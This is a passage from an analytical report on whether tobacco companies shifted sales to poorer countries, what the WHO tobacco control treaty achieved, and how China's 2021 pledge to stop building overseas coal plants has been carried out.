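The averages give small countries the same weight as large ones. By number of cigarettes, subtracting the Chinese monopoly's share from the five companies' total leaves the other four with 40.0% of world sales in 2011 and 34.4% in 2020. Their share fell mostly because China's share of the world market grew. If the monopoly made all of its sales in China and had no competitors there, the other four had about 73% of sales outside China in 2011 and 72% in 2020.

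The data cover only about 5% of low-income countries, so they provide little information about the poorest smokers. Euromonitor, the market research firm that collects the data, has also accepted money from Philip Morris International since 2019.

More than half of the cigarettes in these countries therefore come from a state company that sells mainly to its own citizens. The monopoly was already making those sales, so Western disapproval did not move them to China. Anyone who cites the hundreds of millions of smokers in poorer countries as evidence of displacement has to exclude most Chinese smokers.

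### What disapproval at home explains

Cigarette companies began expanding abroad too early to have been simply responding to shrinking sales at home. American and British firms set up British American Tobacco in 1902 to sell cigarettes outside their home countries. Companies were already taking over Latin American cigarette makers in the 1960s, when smoking was still normal in most American offices and restaurants.

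A company also doesn't need to lose sales at home to want more customers abroad. A pack sold in Seoul earns the same profit whether Americans are smoking more or less. Falling sales at home make the foreign market more attractive only if they leave the company with idle factories, or with cash and managers it has no better use for.

American cigarette companies may have sold more in poorer countries because Americans turned against smoking. The National Academies' *Facilitate International Tobacco Control* reports that American cigarette exports tripled between 1984 and 1994, and that foreign sales rose from 40% of Philip Morris's total in 1990 to 70% in 1996. American cigarette production kept rising until the mid-1990s, so exports more than made up for any sales lost as Americans quit. This could mean that companies were replacing lost customers, or simply that Asian governments had let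 them into markets they already wanted to enter.

Stigma at home is evidently not necessary to make a cigarette company look abroad. When Japan Tobacco bought RJR's foreign business, about half of Japanese men still smoked, and Japan Tobacco's largest shareholder was the finance ministry. China began to restructure its cigarette industry in 2005 to make it internationally competitive, the National Cancer Institute reports, though hardly anyone in China was campaigning against the industry.

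Trade liberalization explains the timing better than stigma in richer countries does. World cigarette exports grew fastest in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when GATT was expanding and governments were signing many regional trade deals and selling state monopolies. Makers of cars, soft drinks and shampoo also moved into newly opened markets in those years, though stigma at home had not driven them abroad.

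Rising incomes are another possible cause, since people who earn more can afford more cigarettes. *Tobacco control in the Russian Federation* reports that Russian incomes were growing by 12% to 16% a year while the real price of cigarettes fell by more than 40% over a decade. At 12% a year, incomes triple in ten years. But competition between the foreign companies may have caused the fall in prices, so income is not a fully separate explanation.

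The National Cancer Institute tried to estimate the separate effects of income and trade on cigarette consumption, using data from more than 100 countries. It measured trade openness as imports of all goods and services relative to the size of the economy. The table shows its results for low-income countries, converted to the percentage rise in cigarette consumption per person associated with a 10% increase in income or trade openness.

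| Consumption data | Years | Effect of 10% higher income | Effect of a 10% higher import share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Cancer Society | 1970–2003 | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| US Department of Agriculture and ERC Group | 1990–2004 | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| American Cancer Society, allowing for cigarette prices | 1990–2003 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| US Department of Agriculture and ERC Group, allowing for cigarette prices | 1990–2004 | 4.2% | 4.9% |

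Income looks more important in one dataset and almost irrelevant in the other. The results are closer when the model includes prices, but those two estimates use only 103 and 139 observations. The model also omits smoking laws, religion and everything else that differs between countries. Income and trade both seem to matter, but the data are too poor to rank them.

Stigma may still have played a role. Managers who expected American smoking to decline had more reason to lobby Washington for trade threats, and they might have accepted a slower opening of Asian markets if their home market had been growing. But they would have achieved little if governments had not forced markets open or put state-owned factories up for sale. The American government discouraged smoking at home while promoting cigarettes abroad, which suggests that its trade officials did not yet share the disapproval of smoking.

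Cigarettes have no single world price, so an American giving up smoking doesn't automatically lead someone in Thailand to start. Rough numbers also suggest that tobacco use did not simply move from rich countries to poorer ones. Between 2000 and 2024, the number of tobacco users fell by about 118 million in the World Health Organization's European and American regions and rose by about 54 million in Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific. Even if displaced companies had caused that entire rise, it would offset less than half of the fall. The companies' effect could still be larger than the rise, because without them the number of users in those three regions might have fallen.

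### Falling rates and steady numbers

Smoking has become less common in poorer countries too. WHO (2025) estimates that 19.5% of people aged 15 and over used tobacco in 2024, down from 33.1% in 2000. These figures are adjusted for differences in age between populations and include smokeless tobacco, such as chewing tobacco.

| Income group | Tobacco use, 2000 | Tobacco use, 2024 | Cigarette smoking, 2024 | Cigarette smokers, 2024 |
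|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.6% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 177 million |
| Upper-middle | 27.5% | 21.5% | 20.4% | 477 million |
| Lower-middle | 45.3% | 20.4% | 7.5% | 163 million |
| Low | 21.9% | 12.1% | 7.4% | 30 million |
| World | 33.1% | 19.5% | 13.8% | 847 million |

About 79% of the world's cigarette smokers live in low- and middle-income countries, but this does not by itself show that smoking has moved there. The share of people who use tobacco has fallen in every income group, and most in lower-middle-income countries. Many tobacco users in those countries, which include India, chew tobacco or smoke local products such as bidis, so they are not customers of transnational cigarette companies.

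The estimates are least reliable for the poorest countries. WHO had enough surveys for only 19 of the 26 low-income countries, and for all countries it uses a model to fill in the years between surveys. WHO also groups countries by their 2024 income, so a country that has grown rich since 2000 counts as rich for the whole period.

The number of tobacco users has fallen much more slowly than the percentage, because there are more people. Without the adjustment for age, the share of adults who use tobacco fell from 32.3% to 19.7%, to about 0.61 of its earlier level. Over the same period the adult population grew by about 43%. Multiplying the two gives the change in users:

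0.61 × 1.43 ≈ 0.87

The number of tobacco users worldwide fell by only 13%, from 1.38 billion to 1.20 billion. In WHO's African region, the share of adults who use tobacco fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, but the number of users rose from 59 million to about 65 million.

Press releases have confused the number of tobacco users with the percentage of people who use tobacco. PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), from WHO's office for the Americas, describes a drop of 120 million users since 2010 as "a 27% drop in relative terms". The 27% is the expected fall in that percentage between 2010 and 2025. The number of users is expected to fall by about 9%.

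Cigarette companies can maintain their profits even when the number of smokers falls. Suppose a pack sells for $5, made up of $3 in tax, $1 for making and selling it, and $1 in profit. A company that sells 100 packs earns $100. If it raises the price by 50 cents and sales fall to 80 packs, it earns $1.50 on each, or $120. Most smokers are addicted, so a 10% price rise loses the company fewer customers than it would lose a biscuit maker. High taxes also make the increase less noticeable, because 50 cents raises the company's profit per pack by half but the price the smoker pays by only a tenth.

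This works best where a few companies dominate and none wants a price war, as in most of the world's cigarette markets. Transnational companies reported record share prices and financial returns in the years after 2011, although smoking was becoming less common in every income group. They are also selling other products to people who have quit cigarettes or never smoked. More than 100 million people now vape, according to BMJ Group's *Tobacco industry “fighting back” with new nicotine products, WHO warns*, and WHO's count of tobacco users leaves out anyone who only vapes.

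## Whether the tobacco treaty reached the markets the industry moved to

By the time governments agreed on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), the big cigarette companies had already established themselves in much of Asia and Eastern Europe. Nearly every country has since joined the treaty, and researchers have more than ten years of data on what followed, but the two main studies of its effect on smoking seem to contradict each other.

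### What the treaty requires

Poorer countries had good reason to want a treaty, because their small health ministries had fewer lawyers than the cigarette companies. During the negotiations from 1999 to 2003, African and South-East Asian governments pressed for a strict text, while the United States, Germany and Japan tried to soften it. Some poorer countries also wanted financial help. The United Nations' official record of the treaty's members and their declarations, *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, includes Brazil's declaration that the treaty must raise money to help farmers in developing countries find alternatives to tobacco, and that nothing in it prohibited growing the crop.

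According to Convenience Store News' *U.S. Signs Global Tobacco Treaty*, members must ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship unless their constitution prevents it, and must put health warnings on at least 30% of the front and back of every pack. They must also protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and other indoor public places. The treaty describes tax as an effective way to reduce smoking but lets each government set the rate. WHO recommends that tax make up at least 75% of the retail price.

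Article 5.3, on lobbying, requires members to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry" (quoted in Matthes and Zatoński 2019, *Tobacco control and sustainable development*).

A separate agreement, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, took effect only in 2018. It deals with smuggling, which had helped companies get their brands into closed markets. The protocol has 71 members, compared with 183 for the main treaty, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* (2025).

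### Who joined, and how late

The treaty's 183 members, including the European Union, cover about 90% of the world's population. China, India, Japan and Russia all belong. The United States signed in May 2004. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *United States Signs Tobacco Control Treaty* (2004) described submission to the Senate as the next step, but the country never ratified the treaty and can attend the members' conferences only as a non-voting observer. Argentina, Cuba, Haiti, Morocco and Switzerland also signed without ratifying, and Indonesia never signed.

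The United States' absence from the treaty matters less than it would if the treaty restricted production. A Thai law on pack warnings applies to Philip Morris cigarettes whether or not the United States is a member. Indonesia's absence leaves the world's fifth-largest cigarette market outside the treaty.

The treaty reached most of the new markets long after the companies did. The table compares some of the dates.

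| Country | What foreign companies did | Country joined the treaty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Had 2.9% of the market in 1988 and then grew quickly | 2005 | 17 years |
| Thailand | Won access through a trade ruling in 1990 | 2004 | 14 years |
| Uzbekistan | British American Tobacco invested heavily in the 1990s | 2012 | At least 12 years |
| Nigeria | British American Tobacco built a large factory in 2003 | 2005 | 2 years |
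| Ethiopia | Japan Tobacco bought a majority of the state company in 2016 and 2017 | 2014 | None |

The treaty came too late to affect how companies first entered South Korea or Uzbekistan. In Ethiopia, by contrast, Japan Tobacco bought into a market whose government had already accepted the treaty's obligations. Joining the treaty doesn't guarantee that a country will pass the required laws, and some countries regulated tobacco before they joined. Thailand, for example, had already banned cigarette advertising when foreign brands arrived.

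### No penalty for ignoring it

A member that ignores the treaty faces no fine or trade sanction. Members can agree in advance to binding arbitration of their disputes, as Belgium and Azerbaijan have, but they don't have to. The Czech Republic declared that the detailed guidelines members adopt create no legal obligations, and that Article 5.3 still allows governments to cooperate with the industry where necessary.

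At their November 2025 conference, the treaty's members noted that a voluntary scheme for reviewing one another's progress could not begin because too few countries were interested, according to the Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2025). The conference also barred members with unpaid dues from seats on its governing bureau, a penalty that does not apply to members that fail to ban cigarette advertising.

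### Cigarettes per adult

The number of cigarettes smoked per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a continued fall after 2003 would not show that the treaty worked. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the fall became faster after that, using data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that account for more than 95% of the world's cigarette consumption.

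For their first method, they fitted a trend to the yearly changes in consumption before 2003 and checked whether later changes departed from it. If the treaty had worked, the annual falls should have grown. Instead, they appear to have shrunk by about 24 cigarettes per adult, although the estimate's 95% range just included no change. The conclusion was the same when they replaced 2003 with 1999, when negotiations began, or with the year the treaty became binding in each country.

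The second method forecast each country's cigarette consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of human development, using the relationships that held before 2003. By 2008 the average adult was smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast. Only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the 95% range, so the treaty could have made no difference or even reduced smoking somewhat.

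By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that stricter laws in rich countries may have led companies to move their lobbying and marketing to poorer ones. If so, the treaty could have contributed to this shift by tightening the rules mainly where governments could enforce them.

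Displacement could explain at most half of the increase in poorer countries. They have roughly four adults for every one in a rich country, so they smoked about 4 × 500 = 2,000 extra cigarettes for each 1,000 that rich countries avoided. At most 1,000 of those could be due to displacement, because each avoided cigarette can be replaced by no more than one elsewhere. Hoffman and colleagues also mention rising incomes, which could explain much of the increase.

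China complicates the displacement theory further. The first method showed a clear change for the worse there, but a state monopoly supplies almost all of China's cigarettes, so foreign companies moving their marketing can hardly have caused it. The same method showed no significant change in lower-middle-income countries, which exclude China, and no significant improvement in high-income countries as a group. Only Europe showed a faster decline, and several European countries had to adopt strict tobacco laws to join the European Union, regardless of the treaty.

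### Young smokers and people who quit

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, counted smokers instead of cigarettes. They measured smoking among people aged 10 to 24, because most lifelong smokers start by 25. They also measured the share of people aged 45 to 59 who had smoked but since quit. Because the 171 countries joined the treaty in different years, they aligned the data by each country's year of ratification and compared the ten years after it with the trend over the ten years before. They analyzed China separately.

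In the other 170 countries, there were 24 million fewer young smokers after ten years than expected from the earlier trend, a reduction of 15.5%. The range around that estimate is wide, from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The percentage of young people who smoked was 7.5% below the trend, with a narrower range of 4.5% to 10.6%. About 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 had quit.

The results by income are almost the reverse of those in the earlier study.

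| Country group | Cigarettes per adult in 2013, compared with forecast (Hoffman and colleagues) | Percentage of young people smoking after ten years, compared with earlier trend (Paraje and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Over 1,000 fewer a year | 11.5% higher |
| Upper-middle income | Over 500 more a year for the three poorer groups together | 11.0% lower |
| Lower-middle income | As above | 6.8% lower |
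| Low income | As above | 36.8% lower |

In high-income countries, the smoking rate among young people still fell, from 23.1% in the year of ratification to 20.6%, but more slowly than the earlier trend predicted.

The estimated 36.8% reduction in youth smoking in low-income countries looks too large. The smoking rate among young people in these countries was 8.7% before ratification, 8.6% in the year of ratification and 8.2% afterwards. For the treaty to have lowered the rate by 36.8%, it would otherwise have had to rise to about 13%, although it had hardly changed before. That prediction comes from extending a curved trend line ten years beyond the data used to draw it, and over that distance a small error in the curve can become a large error in the prediction.

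### How far both studies can be right

The two studies' worldwide results are compatible because the effect Paraje and colleagues found is too small to detect with the earlier study's forecasts. They found 26 million fewer young smokers and additional quitters combined, about 2.4% of the world's 1.1 billion smokers. The world smoked roughly 1,000 cigarettes per adult each year, so 2.4% fewer smokers would mean about 24 fewer cigarettes per adult, compared with the 364 needed for a clear result. The true difference would probably be even smaller, since young smokers tend to smoke less than older ones.

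The treaty might also discourage teenagers from starting to smoke without reducing how much their parents smoke. Where incomes are rising, existing smokers may buy more cigarettes. Total consumption would then rise for some years before falling as a smaller generation of smokers replaced the older one.

Some of the disagreement is about method. Paraje and colleagues object that only five countries ratified in 2003 and that trends from the 1970s are a poor guide to smoking decades later. Hoffman and colleagues had already repeated their analysis using the year the treaty became binding in each country, which weakens the first objection. They had also warned against data like those Paraje and colleagues later used, in which a statistical model fills in missing years and smooths out the sudden changes that these methods are meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues got similar results from the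 65 countries with the best surveys, which partly answers this concern.

Neither study compares members with similar countries that stayed out, because so few did. Any other change around the time of ratification could therefore look like an effect of the treaty. For example, WHO began promoting a standard package of tobacco policies in 2008, and private foundations were starting to pay for tobacco control in poorer countries. *FCTC ratification, smoking prevalence, and GDP per capita* (2022) links each additional year of membership to a drop of 0.36 percentage points in male smoking, but because years of membership increase with time, this estimate also includes a decline that was happening anyway.

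The most useful comparison may be between countries that raised tobacco taxes substantially and those that didn't. In the 23 countries where tax as a share of the retail price rose by at least 10 percentage points between 2008 and 2012, the smoking rate among young people was 21.8% below its earlier trend, compared with 7.1% below in the other 137 countries with data. Governments that raise taxes may also be more serious about other measures, so tax may not explain the whole gap. Still, the treaty seems to have much more effect where a government follows it with a difficult decision of its own, such as a large tax increase.

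### Rules without the means to enforce them

On average, high-income countries have put about two thirds of the treaty's provisions into law, and low- and middle-income countries fewer than half, according to Matthes and Zatoński. The laws are therefore weakest in the countries where companies expect to grow.

Cambodia, a member since 2005, shows which parts of the treaty are easy to adopt. WHO (2025) rates compliance with its advertising ban at 10 out of 10. Compliance with smoke-free rules is 8 out of 10 overall but only 4 in cafés, pubs and bars. Tax makes up 26.4% of the price of cigarettes, which were no less affordable in 2024 than in 2014.

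To reach the recommended 75% tax share, Cambodia would have to roughly triple cigarette prices. If a pack costs $1.00, about 74 cents goes to the maker and shops, and the rest is tax. If they still received 74 cents, the pack would have to cost about $2.94 for tax to make up 75% of the price. Few finance ministers would triple the price of something that many voters buy every day, though a government could do it in stages.

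Small ministries can get expertise they lack from outside. Governments can copy WHO's standard policies and get drafting help from the legal database Tobacco Control Laws (2022). Matthes and Zatoński report that poorer countries with strict laws often had local campaigners who understood national politics and could draw on international networks. But governments still have to pay inspectors to enforce the laws. Cambodia's government spent 110 million riel, or about $27,000, on tobacco control in 2022, and the national program had eight full-time staff. The 2025 conference called domestic funding a core strategy for paying for such programs, so poorer members cannot count on the treaty for much money.

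### Suing Uruguay and Australia

Cigarette companies have also used international agreements against governments that followed the tobacco treaty. In 2010 Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay under a Swiss-Uruguayan investment treaty, objecting to rules that required warnings to cover 80% of each pack and allowed only one version of each brand. In 2016 the arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs. They treated the tobacco treaty as evidence that Uruguay's rules were reasonable, so the treaty gave the country some legal protection even though it has no sanctions of its own.

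Australia passed a law in 2011 requiring plain cigarette packs without logos. Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary earlier that year, after the government announced the plan. The subsidiary then sued Australia under an investment agreement between Hong Kong and Australia. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because the company had reorganized to sue. Tobacco companies also lost in Australia's highest court, and several governments lost a complaint against the law at the World Trade Organization.

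A company can benefit from a case it loses if other governments wait for the result. New Zealand delayed its plain-packaging law while the Australian disputes continued. Matthes and Zatoński report that companies have threatened many smaller, poorer countries with lawsuits over such plans. Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped Uruguay pay its legal bills, but most governments cannot expect such help.

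Companies that lose in court may find another way around the law. The University of Bath's *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025) reports that after tobacco companies failed to overturn Colombia's advertising ban, they replaced large posters with attractive shop displays, often next to sweets. The treaty's ban covers promotion as well as advertising, so the problem in Colombia was enforcement.

### When the government owns the cigarette maker

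Article 5.3 can work only if a government can keep the industry at a distance, but in China the same officials run the tobacco regulator and the national cigarette company. China ratified the treaty in 2005, yet the share of its young people who smoke rose from 10.7% that year to 13.1% afterward. Paraje and colleagues attribute this partly to the state's interest in keeping sales up, and partly to the wide range of cigarette prices, which lets smokers switch to a cheaper brand when taxes rise.

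State ownership may add less direct financial conflict than it seems to, because every government that taxes cigarettes already earns money from smokers. The $5 pack in the earlier example includes $3 of tax and $1 of profit. If new warnings cut sales from 100 packs to 90, a government that only taxes the industry loses $30, while one that also owns the company loses $40, a third more. Ownership also gives people whose careers depend on cigarettes a role inside the government.

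Privatization would remove the state's profit motive, but Matthes and Zatoński conclude from Eastern Europe's experience that privatization can also weaken tobacco control and increase smoking. A state that keeps its monopoly could in principle use it to sell fewer cigarettes, but China's record since 2005 suggests that China has not done so.

### The 2025 conference and what followed

In November 2025, 160 members met in Geneva for the treaty's eleventh conference (COP11). They adopted decisions on the environmental damage from tobacco, on funding, and on a ban on tobacco and nicotine products at all United Nations premises. They also invited governments to consider 30 expert recommendations on making companies legally liable for harm, and measures that go beyond the treaty, such as a permanent ban on sales to people born after a certain year.

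Sassmannshausen (2025) reports in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* that the decisions on pollution and liability are not binding and that a proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed. Members also ran out of time to agree on the contents of tobacco products and on nicotine addiction. Brazil wanted more measures to prevent addiction to newer products such as e-cigarettes, while Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival text closer to the industry's argument that these products help smokers quit.

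The conference decides by consensus, as Génération Sans Tabac's *COP11* points out, so a company needs only a few sympathetic delegations to delay a decision. Vera Files, a Philippine news organization, reported that officials friendly to the tobacco industry dominated the Philippine delegation, although Article 5.3 should have kept the industry's influence out. Campaigners made similar complaints about other countries. But they have an interest in blaming the industry for their defeats, and some governments may sincerely think e-cigarettes reduce harm.

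Members of the smuggling protocol met the following week and adopted stronger decisions on licensing and controlling key inputs for making cigarettes, according to the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *COP11 Marks Critical Progress in Global Tobacco Control* (2025). Controlling inputs could reach illegal factories that ignore advertising and tax laws, because they still need materials such as filter fiber, which only a few companies make. But the protocol's 71 members would have to enforce the controls, and even rich members struggle with enforcement. In September 2026 the European Union's auditors found that fragmented enforcement and uncoordinated policies were failing to stop the illegal trade in Europe, according to Sassmannshausen's *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (2026).

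Tobacco companies often cite smuggling as a reason to keep taxes low. The University of Bath disputes this, noting that countries with higher tobacco taxes tend to have less illegal trade. In Britain, cigarette prices rose steadily while the tax lost to illegal sales fell from £2.5 billion in 2000/01 to £1.4 billion in 2023/24. Falling smoking rates may explain part of that drop. Companies and governments have made more than 100 agreements to fight smuggling, but there is no evidence that these agreements have reduced it.

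The industry is expanding into products that many national laws do not cover. In May 2026 WHO warned that about 160 countries had no specific rules for nicotine pouches, small packets that users place under the lip, although sales were growing quickly (Radio Generation, *WHO urges global crackdown on tobacco products targeting children and teenagers*, 2026). The treaty's members will take up the postponed debate on nicotine addiction only when they meet in Armenia in 2027.

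## China's 2021 pledge to stop building coal plants abroad

In September 2021, President Xi Jinping told the United Nations General Assembly that China would stop building coal plants in other countries, though no treaty obliged it to. Until then, China had been the obvious country to take over projects that other lenders gave up. From 2013, China, Japan and South Korea supplied more than 95% of the public foreign finance for coal power. In 2021, within about five months of one another, all three promised to stop.

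### The order of exits

The World Bank and the US government decided in 2013 to stop financing coal plants abroad except in rare cases. Other Western public lenders pulled back too, and many commercial banks later restricted their coal lending. But a developer in Vietnam or Bangladesh could still borrow from the governments of China, Japan and South Korea.

In April 2021, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, promised to end new public finance for coal plants abroad. In June, Japan and the other G7 countries agreed that by the end of the year they would end direct government support for new overseas coal plants that don't capture their emissions. Xi announced China's pledge in September.

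The last large lender to leave can lower the replacement rate much more than the first. When South Korea withdrew, China was already the world's largest overseas coal financier and could have taken over Korean projects fairly easily. The public lenders that remained after China withdrew had supplied less than 5% of the money, so they would have had to lend about 20 times as much as before to replace all three countries. But these figures leave out private companies and banks in the countries where the plants would be built.

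### What Xi promised

Xi said China would "not build new coal-fired power projects abroad". He did not say whether a plant with a signed contract counted as new, or whether the promise bound private companies. South China Morning Post's *China halts new coal-fired power plants abroad in boost for climate action* reports that observers warned at the time that the private sector would have to follow the government's lead.

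Chinese ministries later issued guidelines that ask all Chinese companies to use the best available technology and act in line with the Paris climate agreement. *Four years on* (Nesan, Qiu and Wang, 2025) reports that four years after the speech, the government had still not put any agency in charge of carrying out the pledge. It also found that state-owned companies and banks stopped almost immediately, while private companies built considerably more coal plants than before. Many of these are captive plants, which serve a factory or industrial park rather than the public grid. Nesan and colleagues call them a gray area and want the pledge to cover them explicitly.

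### Counting the cancelled plants

*Four years on* comes from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research organization founded in Helsinki. Every year CREA and the campaign group People of Asia for Climate Solutions count the coal plants outside China that have Chinese backing. They define Chinese backing broadly enough to include Adani Godda, a plant owned by an Indian company.

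The table combines four of these annual counts. The 2022 cancellations appear in a newspaper report by Ng and Xue. The 2022 operating figure and both 2023 figures appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds increase in coal-fired power plants in operation abroad*.

| Date of count | Cancelled since the pledge | Operating |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22 GW | 7.6 GW |
| August 2023 | 36 GW | 18.1 GW |
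| July 2024 | 42.8 GW | 26.2 GW |
| July 2025 | 59.3 GW | 30.9 GW |

The growth in operating plants is poor evidence that China broke its pledge, because many of them were already under construction when Xi announced it. South Africa's state power company, for example, had been building Kusile for more than a decade when its last two units entered the count in 2025. Nesan and colleagues found that projects rarely stop once construction has begun. The pledge therefore came too late to stop these plants, which will emit an estimated 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes. The cancelled plants would have emitted an estimated 6.1 billion tonnes.

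Plants still in planning or under construction fell from 49.5 GW in July 2024 to 31.4 GW a year later. Most of the drop came from 16.4 GW of cancellations, and another 4.1 GW began operating. Some of the cancellations are uncertain. Nesan and colleagues only presume that Laos has dropped the 2 GW Boualapha plant, and they call the status of the 2.5 GW Xinyi plant in Indonesia unclear. The two would make up more than a quarter of the year's cancellations. Projects can also come back, as a unit at Barisal in Bangladesh did in 2024.

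By September 2026, five years after the pledge, China had cancelled 61.5 GW, or 67%, of the overseas coal capacity it had planned in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says China kept promise to stop funding overseas coal plants*. The Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) adds that 7.1 GW of this was cancelled in the latest year, while 3.3 GW entered construction and 20.5 GW remained in planning.

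These totals do not add up across editions. The 59.3 GW cancelled by 2025 and the 7.1 GW cancelled since would make 66.4 GW, about 5 GW more than the new total of 61.5 GW, so the researchers apparently revised their earlier count. The percentage cancelled also depends on the starting total. If 61.5 GW is 67%, the original plans came to about 92 GW, but the starting total in the 2024 edition was 102 GW, including plants under construction. China has cancelled about 60% of that larger total.

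*No New Coal*, by Morro, Ratan and colleagues, assesses the pledge using Boston University's database of Chinese-backed power plants. The database covers plants of every kind, so it can show whether China's overseas portfolio is moving away from coal. Inside Climate News reports in *For the First Time, China Invests More in Wind and Solar* that Chinese investment in wind and solar power abroad has overtaken investment in coal. A fall in coal investment could produce that result even if investment in renewables did not grow.

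The university's analysis also found that Chinese-funded power plants abroad emitted about as much carbon in 2023 as Malaysia did. This is compatible with the many cancellations CREA reported, because cancelling a plant prevents future emissions but doesn't affect the plants China financed years ago, which are still burning fuel.

### Why China made the promise

The timing suggests that reputation mattered. South Korea and Japan had just agreed to stop financing coal abroad, which would have left China as the only large public lender still doing so. Xi chose to announce the pledge at the United Nations, where it would get the most attention, and the UN and the United States welcomed it. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that it was the first time Beijing had been "willing to extend its emerging climate ambition beyond its borders".

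China may also have given up less business than the size of the project pipeline suggests, because many of the planned plants had trouble finding money, permits or customers. Concern for reputation and weak commercial prospects could easily have combined to produce the pledge, since a government is more likely to yield to criticism when the criticized business isn't worth much. The order of events cannot show how much each contributed.

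### Why the plants were not built

Xi's pledge did not cause every later cancellation. Kenyan judges stopped Lamu, a planned plant of about 1 GW on the Kenyan coast. It lost its environmental license in 2019, two years before the pledge, and a Kenyan court upheld that decision in October 2025. Nesan and colleagues list Lamu as cancelled and treat the case as a warning that projects can return unless China makes its rules clearer.

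Other host countries had their own reasons for dropping coal plants. Pakistan left the Siddiqsons plant out of its plan for new generating capacity, and the utility developing it was reluctant to continue. Nesan and colleagues attribute the cancellation of large plants in South Africa, Turkey and Pakistan to changing national priorities, regulation and poor commercial prospects. They think opposition from residents may have contributed at Xinyi, a plant meant to power an industrial park making glass and solar panel materials.

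Cancellation dates can also be misleading. Zimbabwe accounted for 3.4 GW of the cancellations in the year to July 2026. A year earlier, two of its largest proposals, Sengwa and an extension of Hwange, had already stalled, and Sengwa lacked funding. Some of the newly cancelled capacity therefore probably had little chance of being built even before it was officially cancelled.

If the pledge had an effect, it was most likely by making borrowing more expensive. China's two main policy banks had offered long loans at low interest, and Bangkokbiznews reports that projects could not proceed without them. Suppose the owner of a 700-megawatt plant borrows its full $1 billion cost and repays the loan in equal installments over 20 years. The owner would pay about $74 million a year at 4% interest and about $117 million at 10%. If the plant runs at 60% of capacity, the difference adds about 1.2 cents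 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, which could make coal more expensive than the alternatives.

But interest rates rose around the world in 2022 and 2023, so loans would have become more expensive even without the pledge. A good test would compare Chinese-backed projects with similar coal projects that had no Chinese backing, but CREA counts only the Chinese-backed ones.

The difference between Chinese state and private companies is better evidence of the pledge's effect. Both faced higher interest rates and cheaper solar panels, yet state companies stopped while private ones expanded. This suggests the pledge changed what state companies did. The comparison is imperfect because state companies mostly built plants for public grids, while many private companies needed electricity for their own smelters.

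### Who stepped in

After Chinese lenders withdrew from Orion, a 700-megawatt coal project in Bangladesh, the government sought replacement finance from Cargill Financial Services, Siraj Holding and the State Bank of India. No deal followed, and Bangladesh cancelled the plant in 2025. The effect on electricity supply is less clear, because Nesan and colleagues say in one passage that nobody converted the project to gas and in another that one of its units was converted.

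Gas did replace coal elsewhere. In Cambodia, an 800-megawatt gas project took the place of the 700-megawatt Botum Sakor coal plant. Gas produces roughly half as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as coal, so if both plants ran for the same number of hours, the gas plant would emit about 57% as much:

(800 × 0.5) / 700 ≈ 0.57

Methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines would reduce the saving. The Hassyan plant in the United Arab Emirates also switched from coal to gas.

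CREA's estimate of 6.4 billion tonnes avoided by September 2026 is therefore too high as an estimate of what the pledge achieved. It includes plants that would have failed anyway and leaves out emissions from whatever replaced the rest. Suppose 40% of the cancelled capacity would never have operated. The withdrawn harm is then about 3.8 billion tonnes. If other power plants replace half of that electricity and emit half as much per kilowatt-hour on average, the formula gives

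3.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 1) ≈ −2.9 billion tonnes.

This is less than half of CREA's estimate but still a very large reduction. The shares are invented for illustration, and the pledge would have achieved even less if most of the cancelled plants would never have been built anyway.

Some of the missing electricity may not have been replaced. The Star's *China's coal-fired export ban was cheered by the West* (2026) links the ban to massive blackouts in its headline. In the article, Qiu argues that renewable energy with storage can make power supplies more resilient, although she acknowledges that weak grids limit its use in many developing countries. A tally of avoided carbon dioxide includes the emissions avoided during a blackout but omits the harm, such as hospitals losing power.

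Chinese companies have also built renewable plants abroad. *Fueling developing world's energy transition, China takes green energy global* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a 330-megawatt solar plant in Vietnam that generates about 520 million kilowatt-hours a year. A coal plant of the same size running at 60% of capacity would generate more than three times as much, so replacing coal with the same capacity of solar leaves a large gap in supply.

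Private Chinese companies were the main group to continue with coal. *中國五年取消 61.5 GW 海外煤電計畫 牽動全球能源轉型* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of agency reports, describes them as far less active and far weaker financially than state companies once were. Local lenders can also finance coal projects, since Xi's pledge does not bind them. Indonesian banks, for instance, have financed a coal-powered aluminum smelter that the local mining group Adaro is building in North Kalimantan. One loan does not show that local lenders have replaced Chinese policy banks on a large scale, particularly since the smelter is an Indonesian company's project.

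### Captive plants in Indonesia

Indonesia has large deposits of nickel, which goes into stainless steel and electric car batteries. In 2020 it banned exports of raw nickel ore, so companies that wanted the metal had to process it there. Chinese companies now control more than 75% of the country's nickel refining capacity. Smelters need a lot of electricity at all hours and are often on islands with weak grids, so many of them get their power from their own coal plants.

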